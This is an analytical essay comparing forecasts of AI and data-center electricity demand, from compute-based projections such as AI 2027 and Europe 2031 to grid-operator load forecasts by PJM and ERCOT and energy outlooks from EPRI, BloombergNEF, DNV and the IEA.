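Dean then assumed that, as energy efficiency improved, the power needed per H100-equivalent, including the rest of the data center, would fall from 1 kW for chips made in 2024 to 0.55 kW for those made in 2027. Total power therefore rises more slowly than compute, from 9 GW at the end of 2024 to 15 GW at the end of 2025, 29 GW at the end of 2026 and 62 GW at the end of 2027. He estimated that about 50 GW of the 2027 total would be in the United States. His production estimates do not depend on the very rapid AI progress depicted in *AI 2027*, but his account of how the leading company uses its chips largely does.

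Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about Europe's position in AI, reports that the AI Futures Project estimated 435 GW worldwide for 2030. To get there from 62 GW in 2027, power would have to grow 1.9 times a year, the same pace as before 2027. That is hard to reconcile with Dean's expectation that a shortage of chip-factory capacity would slow growth in output to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. If additions grew 25% a year from the 33 GW his model adds in 2027, the total in 2030 would be roughly 220 GW, or somewhat more if each new chip drew more power.

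The AI Futures Project has since lowered its estimate for 2030 to 300 GW, according to a May 2026 draft of the forecast by Europe 2031. The draft extends the series by one year with a logistic (S-shaped) curve, on which growth slows as the total approaches a ceiling, and projects 373 GW in 2031.

The later version keeps that result, rounded to about 370 GW, and starts from roughly 30 GW at the beginning of 2026. Europe 2031 describes annual growth slowing from 3.4 times in the past to around 2.2 times today and 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of limits on the machines that make advanced chips. Growth averages about 1.5 times a year over the six years.

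The projection depends almost entirely on when growth slows. Starting from 30 GW, AI power demand would reach only 114 GW after six years if it grew by a factor of 1.25 each year, but 3,400 GW, several times the average output of all US power plants, if it grew by a factor of 2.2. Europe 2031's figure falls between these mostly because of the growth path it assumes for the intervening years, and a slowdown one year earlier or later would change the figure by a large fraction.

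### From world gigawatts to a share of US electricity

Europe 2031 expects China to have around 15% of AI capacity in 2031, Europe about 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States about 11%. The remaining 69% is the US share:

0.69 × 370 GW = 255 GW.

At full load, 255 GW would use 2,234 TWh a year, half of what US power plants generated in 2025. The worldwide 370 GW would use 3,241 TWh, about a tenth of world electricity.

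At a load factor of 70%, the middle of the range Epoch AI reports for large sites, US AI electricity use falls to 1,564 TWh, or 35% of 2025 generation. If the country built new plants for this load and nothing else changed, AI would use 26% of the larger total generation. The world share falls to 7%.

Europe 2031 gets its US figure of 255 GW by subtracting other regions' capacity from the world total. It counted existing and announced sites in Europe, which came to almost 21 GW, but did not check the US figure against sites there. The AI Futures Project gives the United States an even larger share, 84% of 300 GW in 2030, or 252 GW, so the two forecasts reach nearly the same US capacity a year apart. US capacity would depend less on policy elsewhere than on the world total. In a scenario where Europe triples its share to 15%, Europe 2031 lowers the US share by about nine percentage points,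 which would still leave the United States about 220 GW.

### Extending the trend to 2035

Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, extends the EPRI projection from 2030 to 2035. In that projection, US AI capacity grows tenfold, from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. Continued growth at the same rate, 1.58 times a year, would bring it to 500 GW in 2035. Horton notes that this would require more electricity per year than all US customers now buy.

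That comparison holds only if the data centers run at nearly full capacity. Retail electricity sales in 2025 were 4,058 TWh, and 500 GW of data centers would use that much only at a load factor of 93% or higher. At 70%, they would use 3,066 TWh, about three quarters of present sales. If supply grew to match, AI would use 41% of US generation.

Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, does not predict that this will happen. She uses the number to argue that AI companies must invest much more in energy infrastructure now if they want compute to keep growing smoothly through the 2030s, because power plants and grid equipment take years to obtain. Otherwise, she expects that either the United States will decide that training more capable models is not a priority, perhaps as part of an international slowdown, or growth will slow without anyone choosing it.

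Horton's 500 GW looks less extreme beside other projections from compute. Europe 2031, which already includes a sharp slowdown, puts US capacity at half that figure by 2031. If capacity kept growing 25% a year after that, it would pass 500 GW around the end of 2034. On a logistic curve, growth would fall below that rate, and capacity would reach 500 GW later or possibly never.

The table compares the projections. The percentages are of 2025 US electricity generation for US projections, and of expected 2030 world electricity consumption for world projections.

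| Projection | Region | Start | Growth per year | Result | Share at full load | Share at 70% load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | World | 5–10 GW, 2024 | 2 times | 485 GW, 2030 | 13% | 9% |
| RAND | World | 10.7 GW, start of 2025 | 1.8 times | 327 GW, end of 2030 | 9% | 6% |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | World | 9 GW, end of 2024 | 1.9 times | 435 GW, 2030 | 12% | 8% |
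| Europe 2031 | World | 30 GW, start of 2026 | 2.2 times, slowing to 1.25 | 370 GW, 2031 | 10% | 7% |
| EPRI | US | 5 GW, 2025 | 1.6 times | 50 GW, 2030 | 10% | 7% |
| Horton | US | 5 GW, 2025 | 1.6 times | 500 GW, 2035 | 99% | 69% |

By this method, AI would use between 6% and 13% of the world's electricity around 2030. The US figure is far less certain, because it depends on the world total and on how much of it the country hosts. EPRI's 50 GW and Europe 2031's 255 GW are a year apart but differ by a factor of five.

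### Eric Schmidt's 99%

Two much-quoted figures for AI's electricity demand are not derived from compute growth. One comes from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who told the House Energy and Commerce Committee on April 9, 2025, that many people think the industry's demand will go "from 3% to 99% of total generation" (Iyer's *Transcript*, 2025). He named no study, year or country.

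*Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025) mentions data centers of up to 10 GW and computing that could need "potentially 100x more energy", also without a source. This does not explain the 99% figure either, because a hundredfold increase from 3% would be three times today's total generation. Schmidt may have meant to say 9%, though nothing in his testimony confirms this. EPRI had projected in May 2024 that data centers could rise from 4% of US electricity to as much as 9.1% by 2030.

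In the next sentence, Schmidt told the committee that one of the estimates he considered most likely was that data centers would need 29 GW more by 2027 and 67 GW more by 2030. It is unclear whether the second number includes the first. Running at full power, the added load would equal 13% of US generation in 2025 if it does and 19% if it does not, both a small fraction of his more famous estimate.

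Retellings inflated the 99% claim. Within a week, *Eric Schmidt says AI could eat 99% of the world's energy* (Gülen, 2025) had extended it from electricity generation to all the world's energy. By May, Fanatical Futurist (2025) was applying it to the planet's electricity and giving 2030 as the date. The 99% figure comes from a remark about what unnamed people believe, so it deserves no weight as a forecast.

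### OpenAI's 250 gigawatts

The other figure, a total of 250 GW of compute by 2033, is a company's ambition. Gardizy and Efrati (2025), in *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?*, a newsletter from The Information, reported that OpenAI's chief executive had floated it internally. They equated it to about a third of peak US power consumption. As with Aschenbrenner's table, the comparison does not mean that all of the compute would be in the United States. Colvin (2025), in a report for *Fortune*, placed the data centers "in the U.S. and elsewhere worldwide".

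A target of this kind is what a company would like to have. Forecasting what it will have also requires judging whether it can raise the money, get the chips and power, and outbid its competitors for them. Bloomberg columnist Denning (2025), in *Altman's AI Power Grab Is Tone Deaf and Infeasible*, treated the number as a target and rejected it on practical grounds. Adding up every company's targets would also count many of the same buildings twice, because OpenAI rents much of its capacity from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

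OpenAI's later plans are much smaller. It had 1.9 GW in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes an April 2026 memo in which OpenAI planned for 30 GW by 2030 and had identified over 8 GW of that. If OpenAI has 12 GW at the end of 2027, it would need to grow about 1.4 times a year to reach 30 GW in 2030. Reaching 250 GW in 2033 would then require doubling its capacity every year for three years.

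OpenAI would also have to reach 250 GW while the rest of the industry grew slowly. If the world total for AI power in Europe 2031's forecast kept growing 25% a year after 2031, it would be about 580 GW in 2033. OpenAI's 250 GW would be 43% of that, up from about 6% at the end of 2025.

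## How utilities and grid operators forecast demand

Utilities and grid operators plan around a load forecast, their own estimate of future electricity demand. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and in Washington, DC, publishes a new forecast every January. Its forecasters estimate what homes, shops and factories will need, then add demand from data centers, using lists of projects that have asked utilities for power. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the grid operator for most of Texas, also uses such lists to add data centers to its forecast. In 2026 its list grew so long that ERCOT called the resulting forecast too high.

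### The base forecast

According to PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2026), its forecasters estimate household demand by multiplying the number of customers by average use per customer. They base the number of customers on a household forecast from the consultancy Moody's Analytics. Average use depends on the weather, household size, income, which appliances people own (including second refrigerators) and how efficient those appliances are. For offices and shops, forecasters combine service employment, service output and working-age population into one index of activity. For factories, they use industrial output and the electricity each industry needs per unit of output. They fit these relationships to about ten years of data, extend them into the future, then add demand from electric vehicles and subtract rooftop solar generation.

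Planners care most about the hour of highest demand. That hour depends on the weather, so PJM runs each future year through the actual weather of every year from 1994 to 2024. It also shifts each weather record by up to six days in either direction, so that a heat wave that once struck on a weekend can fall on a working day. With 31 years and 13 positions for each, this makes

31 × 13 = 403 simulations

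of every future year. The median of the 403 peaks is the base forecast, which the real peak has an even chance of exceeding. For studies of emergency conditions, planners take the 90th percentile instead.

### Adding and discounting data centers

Data center growth does not follow local population or income, so PJM forecasts it separately. Forecasters remove existing data centers' demand from the historical data, forecast everything else, and then add a forecast for existing and new data centers. Without the first step, the model would extend past data center growth into the future, and PJM would count some of it twice. To avoid the same double counting, PJM did not add a battery factory in northern Illinois separately, since the forecast of industrial output already covered it.

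The data center forecast begins with the utilities, which send PJM their expected large loads, meaning single customers big enough to forecast individually. *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025), from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, a state consumer advocate, puts the total requests for the 2026 forecast at 32 GW for 2028, 60 GW for 2030 and 81 GW for 2032. These figures are estimates of what the sites would actually draw. The full capacity that customers asked for was 86 GW for 2030.

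PJM then applied a series of discounts, which *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) sets out utility by utility. A project is "firm" if the customer has signed a binding contract or the utility has committed to building the connection, and "non-firm" otherwise. Unless a utility has evidence for a higher figure, PJM assumes that a data center will draw 70% of the capacity it requests and take at least three years to reach that level. In most areas, PJM excludes non-firm projects before 2030 and counts them at half from then on.

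The table applies these rules to a hypothetical data center that requests 1,000 MW, opens at the start of 2028 and fills up steadily.

| End of year | Counted if firm | Counted if non-firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 233 MW | 0 |
| 2029 | 467 MW | 0 |
| 2030 | 700 MW | 350 MW |

Even after these cuts, the non-firm total was too large to be consistent with any plausible national total, so PJM scaled it down again. It estimated that it hosts about 40% of US data centers, compared that share with published national projections, and concluded that the projections supported growth of up to about 30 GW in its region between 2025 and 2030. That is half of the 60 GW that utilities requested for 2030. The real cut was probably less than half, because the 14 GW requested for 2026 must have included many data centers that were already running or nearly finished.

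If PJM keeps its 40% share, 30 GW of growth there would imply about 75 GW nationwide. EPRI's extrapolation from chips and investment put total US AI capacity at 50 GW in 2030, so a grid operator's forecast can be the higher one, at least in the near term.

### The peak and the reserve margin

PJM (2026) forecasts that summer peak demand will grow from about 156 GW in 2026 to 222 GW in 2036 and 253 GW in 2046, the last year covered. Annual electricity use rises by 582 TWh over the first ten years, equivalent to 66 GW of continuous demand. This almost exactly matches the growth in the peak, as would be expected if most of the new load runs day and night.

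Planners add a reserve margin to the peak, which is extra generating capacity to cover breakdowns and unusually hot or cold weather. With an illustrative margin of 20%, a 222 GW peak requires plants that can reliably supply 267 GW, and each gigawatt of data centers in the forecast adds 1.2 GW to the requirement.

Small changes in the forecast can therefore have a large effect on the expected shortfall. In January 2026, PJM lowered its expected peak for summer 2027 by about 4 GW, largely because of stricter vetting and a weaker economic forecast. That revision alone cut its shortfall against the reserve target by more than half, to about 2.6 GW according to Utility Dive.

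### Texas before and after discounts

ERCOT sorts requests into two classes. ERCOT (2025) defines a "contract" as a project with a signed agreement and money committed. An "officer letter" project has no signed agreement, but an executive of the transmission company has vouched for it in writing. A 2023 state law requires ERCOT to prepare a forecast that includes both.

In April 2026, ERCOT (2026) filed a preliminary forecast that demand on its grid would reach 368 GW in 2032, the last year the forecast covers. The current record is 85.5 GW. Data centers account for more than 235 GW of the 2032 figure, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?*. That is almost as much as the 255 GW that Europe 2031 projects for AI in the whole United States in 2031. At the $30 billion per gigawatt that Maryland's advocate uses, building the data centers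 would cost about $7 trillion.

When the preliminary forecast was filed, ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said it was higher than the growth he expected. Even for the coming summer, it put the 2026 peak at about 112 GW, while Utility Dive reported that ERCOT expected 90.5 to 98 GW.

ERCOT staff explained at a hearing covered by S&P Global that in 2025 they had discounted load requests based on how much of the load in past officer letters had appeared and how much power data centers had actually drawn. They also pushed start dates back by 180 days. The resulting forecast was 60 GW of additional demand by 2031, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT* (2025). The undiscounted 2026 forecast is 282 GW above the record peak by 2032. These figures come from different years and different lists, so they can't be used to calculate the size of the discount, but ERCOT plainly expected only a fraction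 of what its utilities had submitted.

For the 2026 forecast, ERCOT (2026) proposed two alternatives. One is to scale new requests by a realization rate, the share of load that connected on time among the computing projects that utilities had listed in 2025 as due to connect by March 1, 2026. If the rate were 50%, ERCOT would count half of the new requests, or about 118 GW of data centers. The other is to count large loads according to "Batch Zero", ERCOT's first study of large-load requests as a group.

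Because of the uncertainty, the state regulator allowed ERCOT to skip its May report on generating capacity and its 2026 regional transmission plan (ERCOT, 2026). In July, ERCOT was still using the previous year's discounted large loads as a placeholder (ERCOT, 2026).

### One data center, several requests

A developer who needs power quickly has good reason to apply to several utilities and build with whichever answers first. Suppose a company wants one 500 MW data center and applies to three utilities in PJM's region and one in Texas. Each utility reports 500 MW in good faith. PJM's list grows by 1,500 MW and ERCOT's by 500 MW, so the two lists together include 2,000 MW of demand for a data center that will use at most 500 MW.

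PJM's general discounts only partly correct this. The finished data center would draw 350 MW at 70% utilization. If the four sites are equally likely, there is a three-in-four chance that it will be built in PJM's region, so the expected demand there is about 263 MW.

| How PJM counts the three requests | Demand in the forecast |
|---|---|
| Full capacity requested | 1,500 MW |
| 70% utilization | 1,050 MW |
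| 70% utilization, then halved as non-firm | 525 MW |
| 70% utilization, then a quarter for each site | 263 MW |

The method in the last row is new. Under PJM's *Manual 19* (2026), utilities must ask large customers without contracts whether they have applied elsewhere, inside or outside the region, and PJM discounts each request in proportion to the number of sites. If one site has passed important milestones and the others have not, PJM can give that site more weight. If a utility reports a duplicate but not how many sites or megawatts are involved, PJM removes the request. The utility has to rely on the customer's answer, however, and a developer hoping for a quick connection may not want to admit that it has other options.

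### What it costs to be wrong

PJM holds auctions to pay power plants in advance to be available in a given year. A higher load forecast means that PJM has to buy more of this capacity, usually at a higher price, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers. Data centers accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from PJM's last four auctions, according to the market monitor's figures in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). Some of those charges are for data centers that do not yet exist. In November 2026, state consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it took data centers out of the forecast, warning of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026).

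Transmission lines and power plants last for decades, so the effects of a forecasting error can last longer than the boom that caused it, and utilities have overbuilt before. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel argued that if AI companies suffer large losses, households that cannot switch to another grid will pay for equipment nobody needs. It also said that the utilities submitting the requests have a conflict of interest, because they earn a regulated return on the lines they build and so profit from high numbers. As a check, it multiplied the 2028 requests by the cost of building a data center and got about $1 trillion of spending in PJM's region alone. By comparison, four large technology companies and OpenAI were then on course to spend $325 billion on data centers nationwide in 2025.

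Forecasting too low can leave the grid short of power. Pennsylvania's utility regulator commissioned a study of what would happen if data centers kept coming online faster than power plants. In the worst case, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times as often as its planning standard allows, as DiGangi reported in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (2026). When supply runs short, operators first ask the public to save electricity, then lower the voltage. As a last resort, they order utilities to cut customers off, which PJM (2025) calls a "manual load dump".

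Overestimating and underestimating demand are both expensive, so forecasters have a strong case for demanding evidence such as signed contracts or deposits, which are harder to fake than press releases. ComEd, Chicago's utility, says it requires projects of 50 MW or more to post collateral for ten years of transmission charges, which they owe whether or not they use the power. Its parent company, Exelon, has applied similar terms across its six utilities. Exelon's "high probability" data center load then fell from 18 GW to 11 GW, and its wider pipeline fell from about 43 GW to 25 GW, according to Conduit Street's *Exelon Cuts Data Center Demand Forecast After Stricter Review* (2026).

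Deposits are still a weak test of whether a project will be built. About 4 GW of Exelon's remaining 11 GW data center pipeline has agreements backed by roughly $1 billion in collateral, according to T&D World's *Exelon weeds out data center pipeline* (2026). That is about $250 million per gigawatt, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. A speculator with no customers will probably drop out at that price, but a well-funded company may pay it to keep the option of building later.

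Even projects that get built take years to reach full demand. Utility Dive reported that in an earlier forecast for 16 GW of requests with paid deposits, Exelon expected about 10% to be running by 2028, a third by 2030 and three-quarters by 2034. Counting all 16 GW as demand in 2030 would therefore give about three times the amount Exelon expected.

### Why the forecasts stop where they do

Utilities and grid operators forecast load for the years their decisions cover. PJM used the 2028 figure from its latest forecast in its capacity auction and the 2031 figure in its transmission study. The forecast runs to 2046 because power lines and plants last that long, but there is little evidence for the later years. Few data center developers sign contracts for power in the 2040s, and ComEd's collateral covers only ten years.

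PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 66 GW in the first decade and 31 GW in the second, with annual growth falling from 3.6% to 1.3%. The slowdown doesn't depend on an assumption that AI will stall in 2036, because it occurs when the list of requests runs out and growth gradually returns toward the rate implied by population, income and appliances.

None of the model's inputs measures what AI can do, so if AI became able to do most jobs in 2032, the forecast would change only once developers requested more power. Assumptions about AI use do affect the forecast indirectly, because PJM caps its non-firm total using national projections, some of which rest on those assumptions.

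Planners have a practical reason for leaving AI out of their forecasts. They have to decide which substations to enlarge and where to run new lines, and an estimate of worldwide compute does not help with either. A regulator asked to approve a $500 million line will also want evidence that it has a customer, which a trend in training compute does not provide.

### Demand that nobody has requested

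The main criticism of the method is that it follows announced projects and misses demand that no one has yet requested. PJM's record supports this. *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand* (Behr, 2026) reports that PJM's 2021 forecast had peak demand growing by just 0.3% a year. At that rate, peak demand would rise by about 5 GW over ten years from today's level, while the current forecast adds 66 GW. The 2021 forecast came out almost two years before ChatGPT, when few developers were asking for gigawatts, and nothing in the model could have shown that they soon would.

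In Texas, forecasts built from requests have the opposite problem. They overshoot because developers file far more requests than they can use once a boom begins. This method is therefore likely to be too low before a surge in demand and too high during one. The discounts address only the overestimate, because they cannot account for projects that developers have not yet requested power for.

For the first time, PJM has hired an outside forecaster, the consultancy Charles River Associates. Charles River Associates (2026) found that forecasts of US data center capacity in 2030 range from 16 GW to 132 GW. It attributed the spread mainly to different assumptions about AI adoption and how many announced projects get built, and acknowledged that existing models do not fully capture emerging markets. Its study for PJM accounts for AI adoption and shortages of power and materials, according to PJM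 Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026).

For the 2027 forecast, due in January, PJM will compare the utilities' total with the consultant's range. If the total is within the range, PJM will average the estimates. If it is above the range, PJM will discard it and use the other estimates. If it is below, PJM will use the consultant's figure unless the utility chooses to keep its own lower one. This last rule allows the forecast to include demand that no customer has requested, but only if the utility consents. Utilities with high totals have no such choice, so the reform will probably do more to prevent overestimates than underestimates.

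Other changes mostly improve the evidence about known projects. Utilities must now supply data on each customer and let state regulators comment before PJM decides. PJM has begun publishing a yearly comparison of forecast and actual data center load, starting with its *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026). PJM has no queue of its own for large loads and has had to rely on the information utilities send it. In November it asked federal regulators to let it study new large loads and new power plants in a single one-year review, as Howland reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

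Stricter vetting has already changed what PJM plans to buy. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW of generating capacity to make sure data centers would have enough power. After utilities lowered their large-load forecasts, analysts at the bank Jefferies estimated that it might need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

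## Energy-sector outlooks for 2035 and later

Several energy research groups publish projections for 2035 or 2040, although the lists of requested connections that PJM and ERCOT use thin out in the early 2030s. Some groups estimate how fast developers can finish their projects, and others assume how fast businesses will adopt AI. Their US projections now overlap with the lower projections based on compute growth, but their global projections are still far below the compute-based ones.

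### EPRI's range for 2030

*Powering Intelligence*, a brief by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues on EPRI's 2026 study, projects that data centers will use 9–17% of US electricity in 2030, or roughly 380–790 TWh. The projections start from state-by-state data on data centers that are running, under construction or announced. The Low, Medium and High scenarios differ in how many of the unfinished sites developers complete. EPRI's highest projection for 2030 was 9.1% in its 2024 work, about the bottom of the new range.

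Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's December 2024 projections, based on shipments of chips and other equipment, roughly match EPRI's range through 2028. EPRI counted data center buildings instead, so the agreement is fairly good evidence for the near-term projections.

The percentages also depend on demand from other customers. Dividing 380 TWh by 9% gives a US total of about 4,200 TWh, and dividing 790 TWh by 17% gives about 4,650 TWh. Subtracting data centers leaves roughly 3,850 TWh in both cases, close to what all other customers buy today. If electric cars and new factories raise that figure quickly, the same data centers will make up a smaller share of the total.

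Data centers' share of electricity use varies widely by state. Virginia is the only state where it already exceeds 20%, and Blanford and colleagues expect it to reach 39–57% there by 2030. In their Medium scenario, seven more states pass 20%.

### BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035

EPRI's scenarios stop at 2030. BloombergNEF also counts projects, but its forecast runs to 2035. It expects US data center capacity to grow from 118 GW in 2030 to 194 GW in 2035. Tom's Hardware puts the corresponding shares of US electricity at about 12% and 20%.

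The forecast combines announced projects with estimates of how long developers take to finish them. The four largest cloud companies take 5.3 years for preconstruction and construction together. Other developers take 8.4 years, mainly because their preconstruction phase is 2.7 years longer. A project started in July 2026, when the forecast came out, would open in late 2031 if one of the cloud companies built it and in late 2034 if another developer did. Most of the capacity that could be running in 2035 has therefore probably been announced already, at least among the slower developers, who account for 138 GW of the total. Today's projects provide very little information about capacity after 2035.

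The list has a weakness even before then, because many of the developers have never built anything as large as they now plan. Of the 100 largest US projects, 52, totaling 87 GW, belong to companies that have never built a data center. Among experienced developers, the median large project at the end of 2025 was 8.7 times the size of the biggest one its developer had previously delivered. BloombergNEF says this may not lead to cancellations, but it does raise the risk of delay. The forecast also depends on many sites building their own gas plants.

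BloombergNEF forecasts nearly linear growth. It expects the capacity of the largest cloud companies to triple to 57 GW over the decade and everyone else's to nearly quintuple to 138 GW, which implies a current total of about 48 GW. Total capacity would grow by about 16 GW a year to reach 118 GW by the end of 2030, then by about 15 GW a year to reach 194 GW by 2035. The annual growth rate would fall from over 20% to about 10%.

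### What 194 gigawatts and 20% imply together

A load of 194 GW running at full power all year would use 1,699 TWh, which is about 40% of present US consumption and twice the forecast share.

The two figures imply a load factor if we assume a level of demand from other customers. If data centers use 20% of total electricity, they use a quarter as much as all other customers combined. Other US customers used about 3,945 TWh in 2025, based on BloombergNEF's estimate of data centers' current share.

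| Yearly growth in other demand to 2035 | Data centers' use at a 20% share | Implied load factor of 194 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 990 TWh | 58% |
| 1% | 1,090 TWh | 64% |
| 2% | 1,200 TWh | 71% |

Data centers today have about 48 GW of capacity and draw an average of 28 GW, a load factor of 58%, which is at the low end of this range. BloombergNEF's two figures are therefore consistent only if other demand barely grows or data centers run closer to capacity than they do now. The second is plausible, because new sites that are still filling up will make up a smaller fraction of the total by 2035. The same calculation for 2030, with 118 GW and 12%, gives a load factor of 52–58%.

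Applying a load factor of 80%, which is reasonable for a single busy AI site, to 194 GW would give 1,360 TWh a year and overstate BloombergNEF's forecast by up to about a third. The data centers in that forecast would draw an average of 113–137 GW, somewhat more than the 100 GW that Aschenbrenner's cluster would draw at full power.

### Why DNV expects linear growth

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy equipment, looks five years further ahead and expects a much smaller role for AI. Its *Chart of the month* (2026) projects that data centers' electricity use will grow fourfold by 2040, to 5% of the world total, with AI accounting for 3% and ordinary computing for 2%. AI would then use less electricity than either electric-vehicle charging or air conditioning.

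DNV expects demand to grow exponentially at first and then linearly, though still steeply. In a projection this long, the choice between exponential and linear growth affects the result more than almost any other assumption. The IEA's projection that demand from all data centers will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030 is a convenient starting point for comparing the two.

| World data center electricity use after 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
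|---|---|---|
| Continues to double every five years or so | 1,860 TWh | 3,650 TWh |
| Continues to rise by 93 TWh a year | 1,415 TWh | 1,880 TWh |

Four times the 2025 level is 1,940 TWh, so DNV's projection for 2040 is almost exactly what a straight line from the IEA's figures would give. Exponential growth at the IEA's rate would produce nearly twice as much.

DNV gives several reasons for the change. Data centers and their electricity supply require a lot of capital. Shortages of compute and energy, along with the difficulty of fitting AI into existing businesses, slow its spread, so uptake is slower outside the sectors that AI suits best. The number of calculations per unit of energy also keeps doubling every three years, and better algorithms, chip architectures and cooling increase the savings.

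Of these, slow uptake does the most to hold AI's share to 3%. The efficiency assumption is ordinary. Doubling every three years is a gain of 26% a year, the lower of the two historical chip trends that EPRI and Epoch AI used, and amounts to a 32-fold gain by 2040. AI's 3% share would be around 1,160 TWh, about six times the upper estimate of 190 TWh for 2025 based on Epoch AI's chip counts. Together, the gains in efficiency and electricity use would allow the world's AI compute to grow roughly 200-fold in 15 years, or by a factor of 1.4 a year. Starting from half as much electricity in 2025 would raise that factor only to 1.5. By comparison, installed Nvidia compute has been growing by a factor of 2.3 a year.

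DNV's 2040 figure therefore requires a sharp slowdown fairly soon. At a load factor of 70%, 1,160 TWh corresponds to about 190 GW of capacity. Europe 2031 forecasts 370 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2031, even with slowing growth. Both forecasts can be right only if much of that capacity later closes or stands idle.

### The IEA's path to 2035

The IEA also expects bottlenecks, but is less sure that they will last. In 2026, it kept its central projection close to that of its April 2025 report, in which data centers worldwide use about 1,200 TWh in 2035. The 2025 report's "Lift-Off" case, with faster AI adoption and fewer supply problems, reaches about 1,700 TWh, while its "Headwinds" case levels off near 700 TWh. Demand in Lift-Off is already roughly 1,250 TWh in 2030, well above the central projection, so it grows by only about a third over the next five years.

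The IEA thinks shortages of grid connections, equipment and advanced chips have since made the most aggressive scenarios for the next few years less likely. It also thinks the same shortages could lead to higher demand later. Companies are investing to relieve them, and people are taking up uses of AI, such as video generation and agents, that need far more energy than answering a text question. The agency therefore says "there could be an even higher upside case" after 2030, but it doesn't give a number.

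The IEA's main annual report, the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, only slightly changed the projection for data centre electricity demand in 2030. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) puts it at roughly 1,000 TWh in the Stated Policies Scenario, which covers policies that governments have firmly developed. That is double the present level (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the outlook includes 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. At 70% load, they would use 307 TWh a year. That would be about 60% of the growth expected by 2030 if all of them were new and opened by then.

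Data centers' share of world electricity demand stays small partly because total demand is growing too. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026. On a total of nearly 30,000 TWh, that adds about 1,000 TWh, twice what all data centers used in 2025.

BloombergNEF's forecast is hard to reconcile with the IEA's. If the US keeps its present share of about 45%, it would use about 540 TWh in 2035 in the IEA's central case and 765 TWh in Lift-Off. BloombergNEF's 20% is equivalent to 990 TWh or more. Part of the gap arises because the IEA's cases date from early 2025, and the list of US projects has grown a great deal since. The rest comes from a disagreement about how much of that list developers will finish. BloombergNEF has more recent evidence, but its forecast depends heavily on first-time builders, so the true figure for 2035 could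 easily be well below 20% even if demand for AI does not fall.

### A double-digit share of US electricity

| Outlook | Region and year | All data centers | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | United States, 2030 | 9–17% | not given |
| BloombergNEF | United States, 2030 | 12% | not given |
| BloombergNEF | United States, 2035 | 20% | about 10% |
| DNV | North America, 2040 | 16% | 12% |
| IEA | World, 2030 | 3% | not given |
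| DNV | World, 2040 | 5% | 3% |

In 2024, forecasts that computing would use a fifth of US electricity came mainly from people who expected AGI. BloombergNEF, an established energy forecaster, now projects the same share, and even the cautious DNV projects a double-digit share for North America. But these projections cover all data centers and reach those shares later. AI accounts for about half of BloombergNEF's projected data center capacity in 2035, or about a tenth of US electricity if AI sites have about the same utilization as other data centers. Europe 2031's capacity figure implies a 26% share for AI alone in 2031.

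The energy forecasters' shares are also small compared with what some utilities have submitted. Tom's Hardware reports a forecast that data centers will use 22% of the electricity on ERCOT's Texas grid in 2035. In ERCOT's own preliminary forecast, data centers make up 64% of peak demand in 2032.

### What the outlooks assume about the economy

None of these outlooks includes AI that transforms the economy. EPRI and BloombergNEF count data centers, so faster economic growth raises their projections only if it has already led someone to announce one. DNV assumes that AI spreads slowly outside the sectors it suits. The scenarios in the *World Energy Outlook* differ in government policy. One includes only policies already in law or in force, another adds firmly developed plans, and a third works backwards from net-zero emissions in 2050 (Evans, 2026, *IEA*, Carbon Brief).

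Working with the OECD, the IEA separately modelled how much AI could raise productivity task by task and how the resulting economic growth would affect energy use. It estimated that world energy demand in 2035 would be 1–4% higher than without this growth. The estimated increase is small because most of the growth occurs in rich countries and in services such as finance and software, where an extra dollar of output takes relatively little energy.

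An increase of 1–4% in final energy consumption would be about 4 to 17 exajoules, or 1,200 to 4,800 TWh, based on the IEA's figure of 13 exajoules for 3%. The low end equals the electricity that data centers use in 2035 in the agency's central scenario, and the high end is four times as much. Much of the increase would be fuel for vehicles and heating, not electricity. If companies overcame the barriers to using AI, it could also save about 13 exajoules by making factories, buildings and transport more efficient. Those savings would cancel most or all of the increase.

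The oil company Shell built its 2025 energy scenarios around AI. In one of the three, called Surge, AI raises productivity across the world economy, and the stronger growth increases energy demand. A count of data centers would miss this indirect demand. But Surge describes faster growth in an economy much like today's, without robots building more robots or output doubling every few years.

Rough arithmetic shows how much that omission could matter. Suppose each 1% of extra output needs 0.4% more energy, which allows for a large shift toward services and efficiency. An economy growing 20% a year would then need nearly 8% more energy each year, doubling its energy use in less than a decade. The IEA's 1–4% boost would equal about six months of that growth in energy use, or less. Growth led by factories and construction would probably need more energy per unit of output.

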